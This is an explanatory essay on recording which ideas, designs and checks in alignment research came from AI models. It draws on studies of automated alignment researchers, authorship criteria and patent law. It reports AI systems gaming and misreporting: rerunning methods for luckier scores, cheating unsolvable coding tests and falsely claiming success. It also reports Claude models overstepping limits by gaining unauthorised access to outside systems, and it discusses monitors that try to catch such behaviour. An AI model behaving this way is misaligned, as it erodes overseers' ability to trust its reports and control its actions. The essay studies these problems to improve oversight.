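# Recording which ideas, designs and checks came from AI in alignment research

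## Why overseers ask where an idea came from

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, and how to tell whether they do. A typical project might measure how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, then test a training method meant to make this rarer. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI models now do a growing share of it, from proposing the training method to checking the final numbers. Many researchers have become overseers, who choose what the models work on, examine the results and decide whether to rely on them. That decision can matter a lot, because a company may use the results to judge whether its next model is safe to release.

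A finished paper rarely shows an overseer who supplied which part of it. A contribution record shows this by dividing the project into components, which are parts that can be right or wrong by themselves, such as the choice of a benchmark or the script that scores a model's answers. Each component has an origin label showing whether a person, a model or both supplied it. The record also includes the decisions people made during the project and the checks on the work, with the evidence behind them.

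### What a model can contribute

Conception means forming the idea, question, definition or design that later work carries out. An AI model did this for a new algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted in November 2026. The algorithm finds the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, and it solved a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' account in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they then verified the argument and made it simpler and clearer.

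Execution means carrying out a design by writing code, running experiments, analysing data and drafting text. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that plan and act over many steps, using software tools) the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, and the papers' original authors graded what it produced. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, citing unprincipled choices of data and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Still, the agents' code worked, and they failed because of poor research judgment.

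A check is anything a person, model or program does to establish that a piece of work is right. For *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one instance of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led the analysis and a separate instance audited it. The second instance found that the central claim was false, even though two instances of one model may well share blind spots. The published paper contains the corrected analysis.

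### Credit, responsibility and where to look

A contribution record can give credit, assign responsibility or show people what to check. One entry may not serve all three purposes, since even credit and responsibility depend on different things. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues pointed out in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that the conditions for praise are stricter than those for blame. A person deserves credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or gave something up, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. So a researcher who has a model write a paper and publishes it unread deserves little credit if the paper is right and is still responsible if it is wrong. In *AI and Responsible Authorship* (2024), Robert Pennock treats scientific authorship as mostly a matter of responsibility. In his view, an author is the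 person who vouches for the paper as a fair account of the evidence, whoever wrote the sentences.

Verification needs different information from credit or responsibility. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) studies when the model Claude Opus 5 takes up false claims, and includes an unusually full statement of who did what. Justin Bronder chose the research questions, made the final decisions on design and interpretation, reviewed the evidence, and accepts sole responsibility for the paper. An OpenAI model acted as "research architect" and drafted the text. Instances of Claude Opus 5 wrote reviews that covered the raw data and the statistics, and Claude Fable 5 combined those reviews. Bronder acknowledges the models as full research participants but does not list them as authors.

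Suppose an overseer has one afternoon to spend on this paper. The responsibility entry doesn't help them choose what to check, because it is the same for every component, and the credit entry is almost as even. They would learn more from the fact that the model whose behaviour the statistics describe also reviewed those statistics, though this hardly matters for credit or responsibility. That may be harmless, since recomputing a percentage doesn't require impartiality, but a person's recalculation could add something. Small components can also matter to an overseer. Nobody would be acknowledged for writing a forty-line script that determines which answers count as honest, yet every number in a paper may depend on it.

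Porsdam Mann and colleagues also wrote that people who vet a text can give machine-written passages extra attention only if they know that a model was involved. They wanted this extra attention because language models could not assess the quality of the information they used, which describes the models of early 2023 better than today's. A more recent argument does not depend on the models being weak.

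### Errors that reviewers approve

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that a lab could hand its alignment research to AI agents and end up confidently wrong, even if none of the agents meant any harm. They set aside sabotage by scheming models, which covertly pursue a hidden goal, and think ordinary error is enough to cause this outcome.

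The argument starts from a difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts agree on what it looks like. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear test of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they can recognize a picture of a bus even though they cannot write down exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed, and alignment research seems to have many tasks of this kind. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the stand-ins reveal about what a powerful model would do in that position,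 and they have no known answers to check that judgment against.

Developers train models partly on human approval. Where human judgment is systematically wrong, training rewards whatever satisfies the reviewer, and the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. A model's mistakes may also differ from a person's. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

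Such errors are dangerous because the research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which the paper defines as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A single faulty result can make the assessment wrong, but so can a set of results that are each right as far as they go. Suppose ten papers each offer some evidence that the next model is safe. Someone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will feel very confident. If all ten rest on one unproven assumption about how models work, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and papers written by copies of one model are more likely than most to share their assumptions. In many sciences later work would expose the mistake, but in alignment it might come to light through a deployed model doing serious harm.

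This argument is a chain of plausible steps more than a finding. Bowkis and colleagues do cite evidence that models mislead people on hard tasks. Given coding problems with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But those are older models and, more importantly, somebody caught the cheating and the false reports. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in a model's research compared with a person's. As a first step towards measuring this, they propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of papers and another team looks for them.

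In their sketch of an early stage of automation, people keep the most important fuzzy judgments. Agents improve methods against metrics set by people, generate test environments and monitor models' outputs for bad behaviour. People choose the targets and the broad directions of research. They also judge whether a result will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has really improved or has only learned to score well, whether the experiments cover enough of the situations that matter, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Then they assemble the safety assessment.

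The division is less clean than it looks, as the authors say. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to read the resulting transcript and how to present what it found. Each decision involves some conception, though most people would describe the task as execution. Agents can make these decisions badly. Those that Kirgis and colleagues tested tried out reasonable hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. An overseer could not have learned about the choice of data from a record that read "question: people; experiments: model". The harm grows once agents also define the metrics, because a flaw in a metric carries over into every later project that optimises against it.

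### Judging the work and judging how it came about

An overseer who cannot fully trust their own direct check of a result can ask how the result was produced. In his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the direct check output-focused evaluation and the examination of how the result was produced process-focused evaluation. For example, a reader could judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by working through the physics, which would be output-focused. Most readers can't do that, so they rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused.

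In practice, people judge work partly by examining it and partly by what they know about whoever produced it. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective would not be convinced without also assuming that Bob couldn't make up such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer might review an employee's code well enough to catch accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones. That review is adequate if the employer has good grounds for thinking that the employee hides nothing. Researchers often have such grounds for trusting a human colleague, who is visibly trying to do good work. Carlsmith thinks they may be harder to find with AIs, and that they matter more as the work becomes harder to judge.

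Origin labels are evidence about the process behind a project. Knowing that a model chose a benchmark doesn't settle whether the benchmark is any good, and it is weak evidence even about the process. Carlsmith has richer evidence in mind, such as studies of how a model's conduct carries over from tasks that people can grade to tasks they can't, or tools for inspecting its internal workings. Overseers can use the label to identify which of that knowledge applies to a given component.

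A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Let *e* be the share of components that contain an error before review, and *m* the chance that a reviewer misses an error that is there. Suppose also that the reviewer never rejects sound work. Then, among the components that pass review, the share still wrong is

*em* / (*em* + 1 − *e*).

With invented figures of 10% for *e* and 20% for *m*, about 2% of the components that pass review are wrong. If *e* stays the same and *m* rises to 60%, which is the kind of change Bowkis and colleagues fear, that share rises to a little over 6%. The components look alike and have passed the same review, but those with the higher *m* are nearly three times as likely to be wrong, so the overseer has more reason to recheck them. The label makes no difference if *e* and *m* are the same for people's work as for models' work, or if *m* is zero, since review then catches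 every error.

### Does it matter who had the idea?

An obvious objection is that whether a result is sound doesn't depend on who conceived it. The network algorithm, for example, works or fails regardless of where the idea came from. Aaronson describes proofs of another famous conjecture, released by Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day, that came with versions a computer can check. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept those proofs without asking who had the idea. It is bad reasoning to mark down a good proof because a machine found it, or to approve a bad experiment because a respected colleague designed it.

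In one case from biology, a research team and an AI agent produced the same idea. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade finding out how certain superbugs pass on their resistance to antibiotics. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent, it proposed five possible explanations within two days, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. The team had years of research to support the hypothesis, while the agent's version, taken alone, was a promising guess. The hypothesis was no more or less true for having come from an agent, but someone who knew only that it had might have guessed, correctly, that it still needed testing.

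The objection is right about truth, and it would settle the matter if overseers could examine every component in full, but they can't. Google DeepMind says ideas have become abundant and relatively easy to produce, while testing them is still slow and takes a lot of resources. In alignment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and report experiments with little human direction) produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. Bowkis and colleagues expect this volume to make reviewers hurry, which would raise *m* for everything.

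Overseers have to choose what to check using information that takes less work to get than the check itself. A component's origin is one such piece of information. Others include how much of the conclusion rests on the component and whether an automatic test already covers it. Origin will add little to these if models go wrong in much the same places as people, or if nearly every component in a project is labelled "model". It could even do harm if reviewers check human contributions less carefully. One way to test whether origin labels help reviewers choose would be to give them the same flawed project with and without the labels and count the faults they find.

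## What automated alignment research records today

Some people who run automated researchers already keep detailed records of what the agents did. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley in which automated alignment researchers (AARs) wrote up 1,601 training methods. An overseer can learn a lot from these write-ups about what each method does, but much less about where its ideas came from.

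Chen and colleagues tested whether AARs could train a known fault out of a model. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, they picked a small open model that showed it, three to five benchmarks on which the AARs would try to improve the model's scores, and a hidden benchmark to test whether the improvement carried over. A team of five AARs, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault for up to 48 hours.

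The AARs were trying to raise a single score. If the untrained model gets *b* on a benchmark and the trained model gets *s*, with 1 as the maximum, the method has closed a share

*c* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

of the gap. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares: multiply them together and, for *n* benchmarks, take the *n*th root. A method that leaves any one benchmark where it was scores zero, so an AAR can't get far by working only on the easiest.

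### From survey to score

Work on a fault begins with a literature survey. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for published methods and write an entry on each, explaining its main idea, when it should help and how to reproduce it. The AARs can consult this survey throughout the run and add to it.

Each AAR also gets a briefing that defines the fault, gives the rules and names each benchmark, along with the model's current score and a one-line hint about how to raise it. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint is to answer using only what the passage states. The briefing includes none of the benchmark questions.

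The AAR starts each cycle in a new session, with a file of notes as its memory of earlier attempts. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few possible methods and writes up its first choice as a "mini-paper". This contains an abstract, a motivation, at least five citations, the training objective, the data, the settings and a declaration about outside models and benchmark data. In one example, on sycophancy, the AAR proposes using conversations in which the user challenges the target model's first answer. The model writes one reply that sticks to the answer and one that gives in, and is trained to favour the first. The AAR writes that this should work better than training the model to copy good replies, because copying never makes giving in less likely.

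The AAR has to finish the mini-paper before training starts, so it contains no results. The system then freezes the text under a permanent identifier and later attaches it to the score. Nobody can rewrite the text to fit the results, for example by claiming to have predicted an unexpected reason that a method worked.

Next, a monitor, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code to check that the AAR hasn't used benchmark data or taken training answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the mini-paper leaves out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. Approval covers only that exact code, so any edit requires another review.

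The AAR's program then trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, using hidden benchmark files that the operating system prevents the AAR from opening. The evaluator also disqualifies the model if it has become clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The AAR posts the score and the code to a shared forum, where the other AARs can build on them in their next cycle.

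A later reader of the forum can compare what an AAR planned with what it ran and what score it got. But the frozen plan does not show how many times the AAR tried it. Chen and colleagues had models read the full log of each run, including the AAR's written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In two-thirds of those cases, an AAR had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and the mini-paper for such a method can still be accurate in every detail. None of the flagged methods became the one Chen and colleagues reported for a fault. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring models caught, and these AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

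A mini-paper may also differ from the code in ways the second monitor does not flag. Chen and colleagues compared the sizes of the methods' training sets using figures from the mini-papers, and warned that the code might have loaded different amounts of data.

### Thirty ideas from people

To compare the AARs with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had spent an average of two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. For an idea to count as their own, they had to come up with the concept themselves, but they could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the proposal.

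The rule is clear, but there is limited evidence that people followed it. The firm that recruited the researchers tracked how long they worked, ran originality checks and had a second expert review every submission. These steps could catch copied text or a proposal written in ten minutes. They would probably miss a researcher who asked a chatbot for a mechanism and then explained it in their own words. The second expert could also make corrections, so some of the ideas may have had two human contributors.

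Chen and colleagues implemented each proposal and trained the model on it three times with different random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AAR method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers submitted their methods without seeing any scores, whereas the AARs could learn from each failure. The AARs' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would be about one standard deviation too high. Some of the AARs' lead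 may therefore be luck. The hidden benchmarks provide firmer evidence that the methods work, since the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten faults, but they don't settle whether AARs have better ideas than people.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 AAR runs from one of the human ideas each and compared them with 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction. AARs in the first group had to implement the person's idea faithfully before changing it, and could abandon it after a fair try. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that these AARs didn't need a person to pick their starting point, but it doesn't show that human ideas add nothing, because the AARs in both groups had read the same survey of human research.

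A method that comes out of a run like this is hard to label. In a related experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of the five AARs in some teams a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams had largely settled on one family of methods. If teams end up with similar methods regardless of whose idea they start from, "human idea, carried out by a model" describes the result poorly. A more useful entry would name the starting idea and show where the AARs moved away from it.

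In an earlier project, human starting points seemed to matter more. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This resembles people overseeing an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude instances reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of work between them.

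The researchers gave each AAR a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or changing how much weight the training examples carried. Without these suggestions, the AARs soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline. The suggestions were too vague for giving them to count as conceiving the final methods, but an overseer who read only "idea: model" would not know that human suggestions had affected the outcome. Anthropic published the suggestions with the project's code. The later AARs may have had less use for human suggestions because they ran on a newer model and started with a literature survey, but neither study tests this explanation.

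The earlier AARs' best method also scored 0.94 on maths tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the AARs hadn't worked on. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training setup. Some AARs found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The researchers concluded that evaluating ideas could become a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. If they are right, recording who designed an evaluation may be more useful than recording who proposed a method.

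### When is an idea the model's own?

The AARs in the later study rarely invented a method from scratch. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the target model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on an approach that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When one of these methods is called "the model's idea", it usually means that a model picked a published approach and varied it.

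For deception, the best human idea and the best method from an automated alignment researcher (AAR) share a core mechanism. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human version focuses on prompts where the model gives in. The AAR's version adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

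Chen and colleagues also had AI judges rate the ideas for novelty on a scale up to 100. The winning AAR method got 39 on sycophancy, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and 42 on power seeking, compared with 41. When the AARs could train only methods that a judge considered surprising enough, the winners' ratings rose to 64 on sycophancy and 66 on power seeking. In simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better than the original winner on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

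It helps an overseer to separate what a method takes from earlier work and what the AAR added. Other researchers have tried the inherited mechanism, and some have reported where it fails, but they may not have tried the AAR's pairs of true and false statements. Shared origins also matter when many methods seem to agree. Nearly all the sycophancy methods could share any weakness in Wei and colleagues' approach, much as Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers all rest on one assumption.

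The citations in a mini-paper are the closest thing to a record of where its ideas came from, but they can be wrong. In the two write-ups on deception, the person and the AAR cite a paper with the same identification number but give different titles, years and authors, so at least one citation is wrong. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking citations as part of either monitor's job. Even a correct citation wouldn't show whether the AAR took its idea from that paper or found the paper afterwards.

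### Rating autonomy task by task

Developers at Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing tried a broader kind of record for a language model they trained with the help of AI agents. *ZGCM-1* (He, Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy on eleven kinds of task. At level 1, AI helps with single steps. At level 2, it carries out a workflow that people have specified. At level 3, it adapts routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it plans and revises its own work towards goals that people have set, and at level 5 it also chooses the goals.

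The team then agreed on a level for each task. These are six of the eleven:

| Task | Individual ratings | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture design | two 1s, six 2s, one 3 | 2 |
| Learning algorithm design | two 1s, five 2s, two 3s | 2 |
| Data acquisition | one 1, two 2s, six 4s | 3 |
| Model evaluation | one 1, one 3, seven 4s | 3 |
| Experimentation and monitoring | one 3, seven 4s, one 5 | 4 |
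| Deployment engineering | one 2, eight 4s | 4 |

The agreed levels roughly separate conception from execution, with people keeping most of the design work and agents running experiments and deploying the model with little help. Contributors disagreed sharply on some tasks. For evaluation, seven put AI at level 4 and one put it at level 1, and the team settled on 3. They may have worked on different parts of the evaluation or understood the scale differently. The team presents the ratings as personal judgments and publishes all 99, so readers can see disagreement they would miss in an average.

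A rating for a whole task can't show which component is faulty. It also measures only how independently the AI worked, not the quality or novelty of what it produced.

### Models that help to test models

The same team gives more detail on how models helped build one of its evaluations, a set of 2,503 short questions that shows which abilities a model has gained or lost during development. Models suggested how to divide up the abilities, drafted questions and reference answers, and wrote candidate scoring programs. Researchers decided what each ability covered, checked the questions, and validated and froze the scoring programs before use. A model also grades the answers to 348 questions that no program could score reliably.

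Repeated audits found ambiguous questions and scoring errors. *ZGCM-1* reports that leaving the revisions to models wasn't enough, because they could repeat earlier assumptions or miss correlated errors. This is one team's experience with one evaluation, but it is a practical reason to record which parts of a test a model wrote. The paper describes the process only as a whole, so someone investigating a suspicious question would still need to find out whether a researcher rewrote it or just approved the model's draft.

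Chen and colleagues also relied on a model for their final test, which used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged how the trained model behaved in them. In an early trial, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and scored the result with a Petri audit. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Models may therefore produce both the fix and much of the evidence that it worked.

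Anthropic has also named a model as the checker in a far larger search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and identified three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these only while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

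Readers of that account know that a Claude model was checking the conduct of Claude models, and they know what each search covered. The coverage matters at least as much, because the label "checked by AI" would apply both to the search that missed an incident and to the one that found it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in the part that assesses whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. Readers can tell from the heading that a model reviewed a case about the company's own models. How much such a review adds depends on what the model could see and whether anyone changed the assessment in response.

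Three outside researchers from METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the same part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

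METR followed this in November with a broader assessment, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this assessment, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A lab that can't release a contribution record in full could do the same, so that readers would at least know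 what kind of evidence they were missing.

### Choices missing from the records

The mini-papers cover the methods AARs proposed but have no place to record the choices people made before the AARs started. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers by hand before admitting each benchmark, and explain their criteria. Their records don't show who picked each benchmark or whether a model suggested it.

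That choice can determine whether a method is useful. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had AARs work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. A mini-paper could describe this method accurately, with matching code and a correctly reported score, even though the method fails to fix the fault.

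The check on general abilities also depends on choices that people made. It uses a few hundred questions per subject, so it detects only large drops. All ten methods that Chen and colleagues selected lowered the target model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but all ten passed. The paper reports this, but an overseer reading the mini-papers wouldn't learn who set the sample sizes or who wrote the one-line hints in the briefings.

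Decisions that a person made but a model prompted are even harder to identify. If an AAR remarks on the forum that one benchmark is too noisy, and a researcher drops it the next day for that reason, the record would show that a person changed the evaluation, but nothing would link the change to the forum post.

In the ZGCM-1 team's regular meeting channels, an AI agent summarises each discussion and sends the resulting tasks to other agents. Those summaries could be good evidence of who decided what. But if the agent turns a passing remark into a task, other agents may carry out a decision that no person remembers making.

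## What authorship rules and patent law count as conception

Journal editors and patent courts were deciding who had contributed what to joint work long before AI models could supply ideas. Medical journals use a set of authorship criteria, many publishers also ask for a list of contributor roles, and US courts have a test for who conceived an invention. All three serve to divide credit, rights or responsibility among people, but an overseer who wants to know what to verify can still learn from each.

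The network algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song is a good test case for these rules because the three researchers were frank about how little of the idea was theirs. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) shows how to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, in linear time, which means that doubling the size of the network only doubles the work. Aaronson explains that computer scientists already had an algorithm that did this using random choices, and another without random choices that came extremely close to linear time. His wife, Dana, spent about two years on the problem. By the researchers' account, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and they then verified and simplified the argument.

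### Four criteria for an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
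2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the version for publication.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A person who devised a clinical trial and a person who only analysed its data can both qualify as authors, because of the "or" in the first criterion. The author list therefore doesn't show who had the idea. ICMJE acknowledges this and strongly encourages journals to publish what each person did.

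The committee also expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts. If a number looks wrong, there should be a person who can explain it. A model is a poor substitute for that person because a new session has no record of why an earlier one made a particular choice unless somebody saved the log.

ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A model that supplied the entire conception of a study would still be ineligible for this reason, however capable it was or good its ideas were. The human authors are responsible for anything the model produced and should review it carefully.

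ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under the principles in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. In *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE warns that hiding AI use may be misconduct in some circumstances. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, it advises editors to ask about AI use and to bear in mind that some authors may not admit to it.

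ICMJE says authors should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. It gives no example of a model that supplied the hypothesis or the study design. Its general request that authors describe how they used AI would cover such a case, but authors who work from the examples could easily report that a chatbot polished their English and omit that it also suggested the research question.

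Khanna, Putterman and Song were not writing for a medical journal, so these criteria did not apply to them. If the criteria had applied, they would easily satisfy three, since they revised the work, published it under their names and can answer for it. It is less clear whether they would meet the remaining one, which requires a substantial contribution to the work's conception, design or data. They could argue that verifying a proof is the mathematical equivalent of analysing data. If an editor rejected that argument, nobody would meet all four criteria, because the model would have made the substantial contribution while the people accepted accountability for it. Pennock, who sees an author as the person who vouches for a paper, would readily call all three of them authors.

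### Fourteen contributor roles

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) separates kinds of work that the ICMJE criteria combine. The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) made it a formal standard in 2022. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) gives example tasks for each role. It also cites a study that found that 22.5% of the 2024 articles, preprints and conference papers in a large research database used CRediT.

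The definitions below are shortened from NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022). NISO lists the roles alphabetically and does not group them. The table sorts them by the main kind of work in each definition, and its last column shows any other kinds of work that the definition or example tasks cover.

| Role | What it covers | Mainly | Also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas; research goals and aims | Conception | – |
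| Methodology | Designing methods; creating models | Conception | Execution |
| Investigation | Performing experiments; collecting evidence | Execution | Conception |
| Formal analysis | Applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to data | Execution | Conception |
| Software | Designing and writing programs; testing existing code | Execution | Conception, check |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data | Execution | – |
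| Visualization | Presenting data and results visually | Execution | – |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft | Execution | – |
| Writing – review & editing | Critical review, commentary and revision | Execution | Check |
| Validation | Verifying that results and other outputs can be reproduced | Check | – |
| Supervision | Oversight and leadership of the research | Other | Conception, check |
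| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Other | – |
| Resources | Providing materials, instruments or computing | Other | – |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining money for the project | Other | – |

The roles that include both conception and execution are often the ones an overseer would most like to divide. For example, a forty-line script might determine which answers count as honest. If its entry reads "Software: model", the model may have written code for a definition that a person gave it, or it may have invented the definition too. It may also have been the only one to test the script. An overseer would want to inspect the definition far more if the model invented it.

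Supervision is similarly broad. Hosseini and colleagues' examples include setting milestones, guiding a team as it refines its methods, ensuring the quality of its work, and recording who contributed what. A supervisor may therefore have shaped the design, checked the results, or done neither.

Validation is the only role for checking, and NISO's definition covers verification done "as a part of the activity or separate" from it. So a model that recalculated its own percentages would get the same entry as an outside team that reran the whole experiment.

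Xexéo (2026) points out in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that CRediT's designers had human contributors in mind. CRediT's example tasks include AI only as a technique that a person applies to data. Hosseini and colleagues, who help to run the scheme, write that the current version dates from 2015 and that AI's part in research has grown since then. They say that an update would take coordination and resources that are currently unavailable. Other researchers have proposed labels specifically for AI's contributions.

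Writing a model's name beside a role might tell readers little about what the model contributed, as the minimum spanning tree paper shows. Conceptualization covers both ideas and research goals. The goal of a linear-time algorithm was decades old, and whoever decided to have the model work on it could reasonably claim a share of the role. The model would also get the role because it produced the main ideas. A reader who saw both names under "Conceptualization" could not tell that the algorithm came from the model. The entries for the later work would be more informative, because the researchers' verification counts as Validation and their simplification mostly as Writing – review & editing.

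### Conception in patent law

US patent law has a narrower test, because a patent must name the people who invented what it covers. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a notice to its examiners, cites decisions that define conception as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. A general goal or research plan doesn't qualify.

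Carrying out the idea is called reduction to practice. An inventor usually does this by making the invention and showing that it works for its purpose, though filing a sufficiently detailed patent application also counts.

This standard is a useful test for the label "human idea". Under it, the vague suggestions that people gave the AARs in Anthropic's earlier project were only research plans. The 30 human proposals in Chen and colleagues' study came much closer to conception, because the team could implement each of them. But the test leaves out some things an overseer cares about, such as the choice of research question. Choosing the question would not count as conceiving an invention, even though a bad choice can make a whole project misleading.

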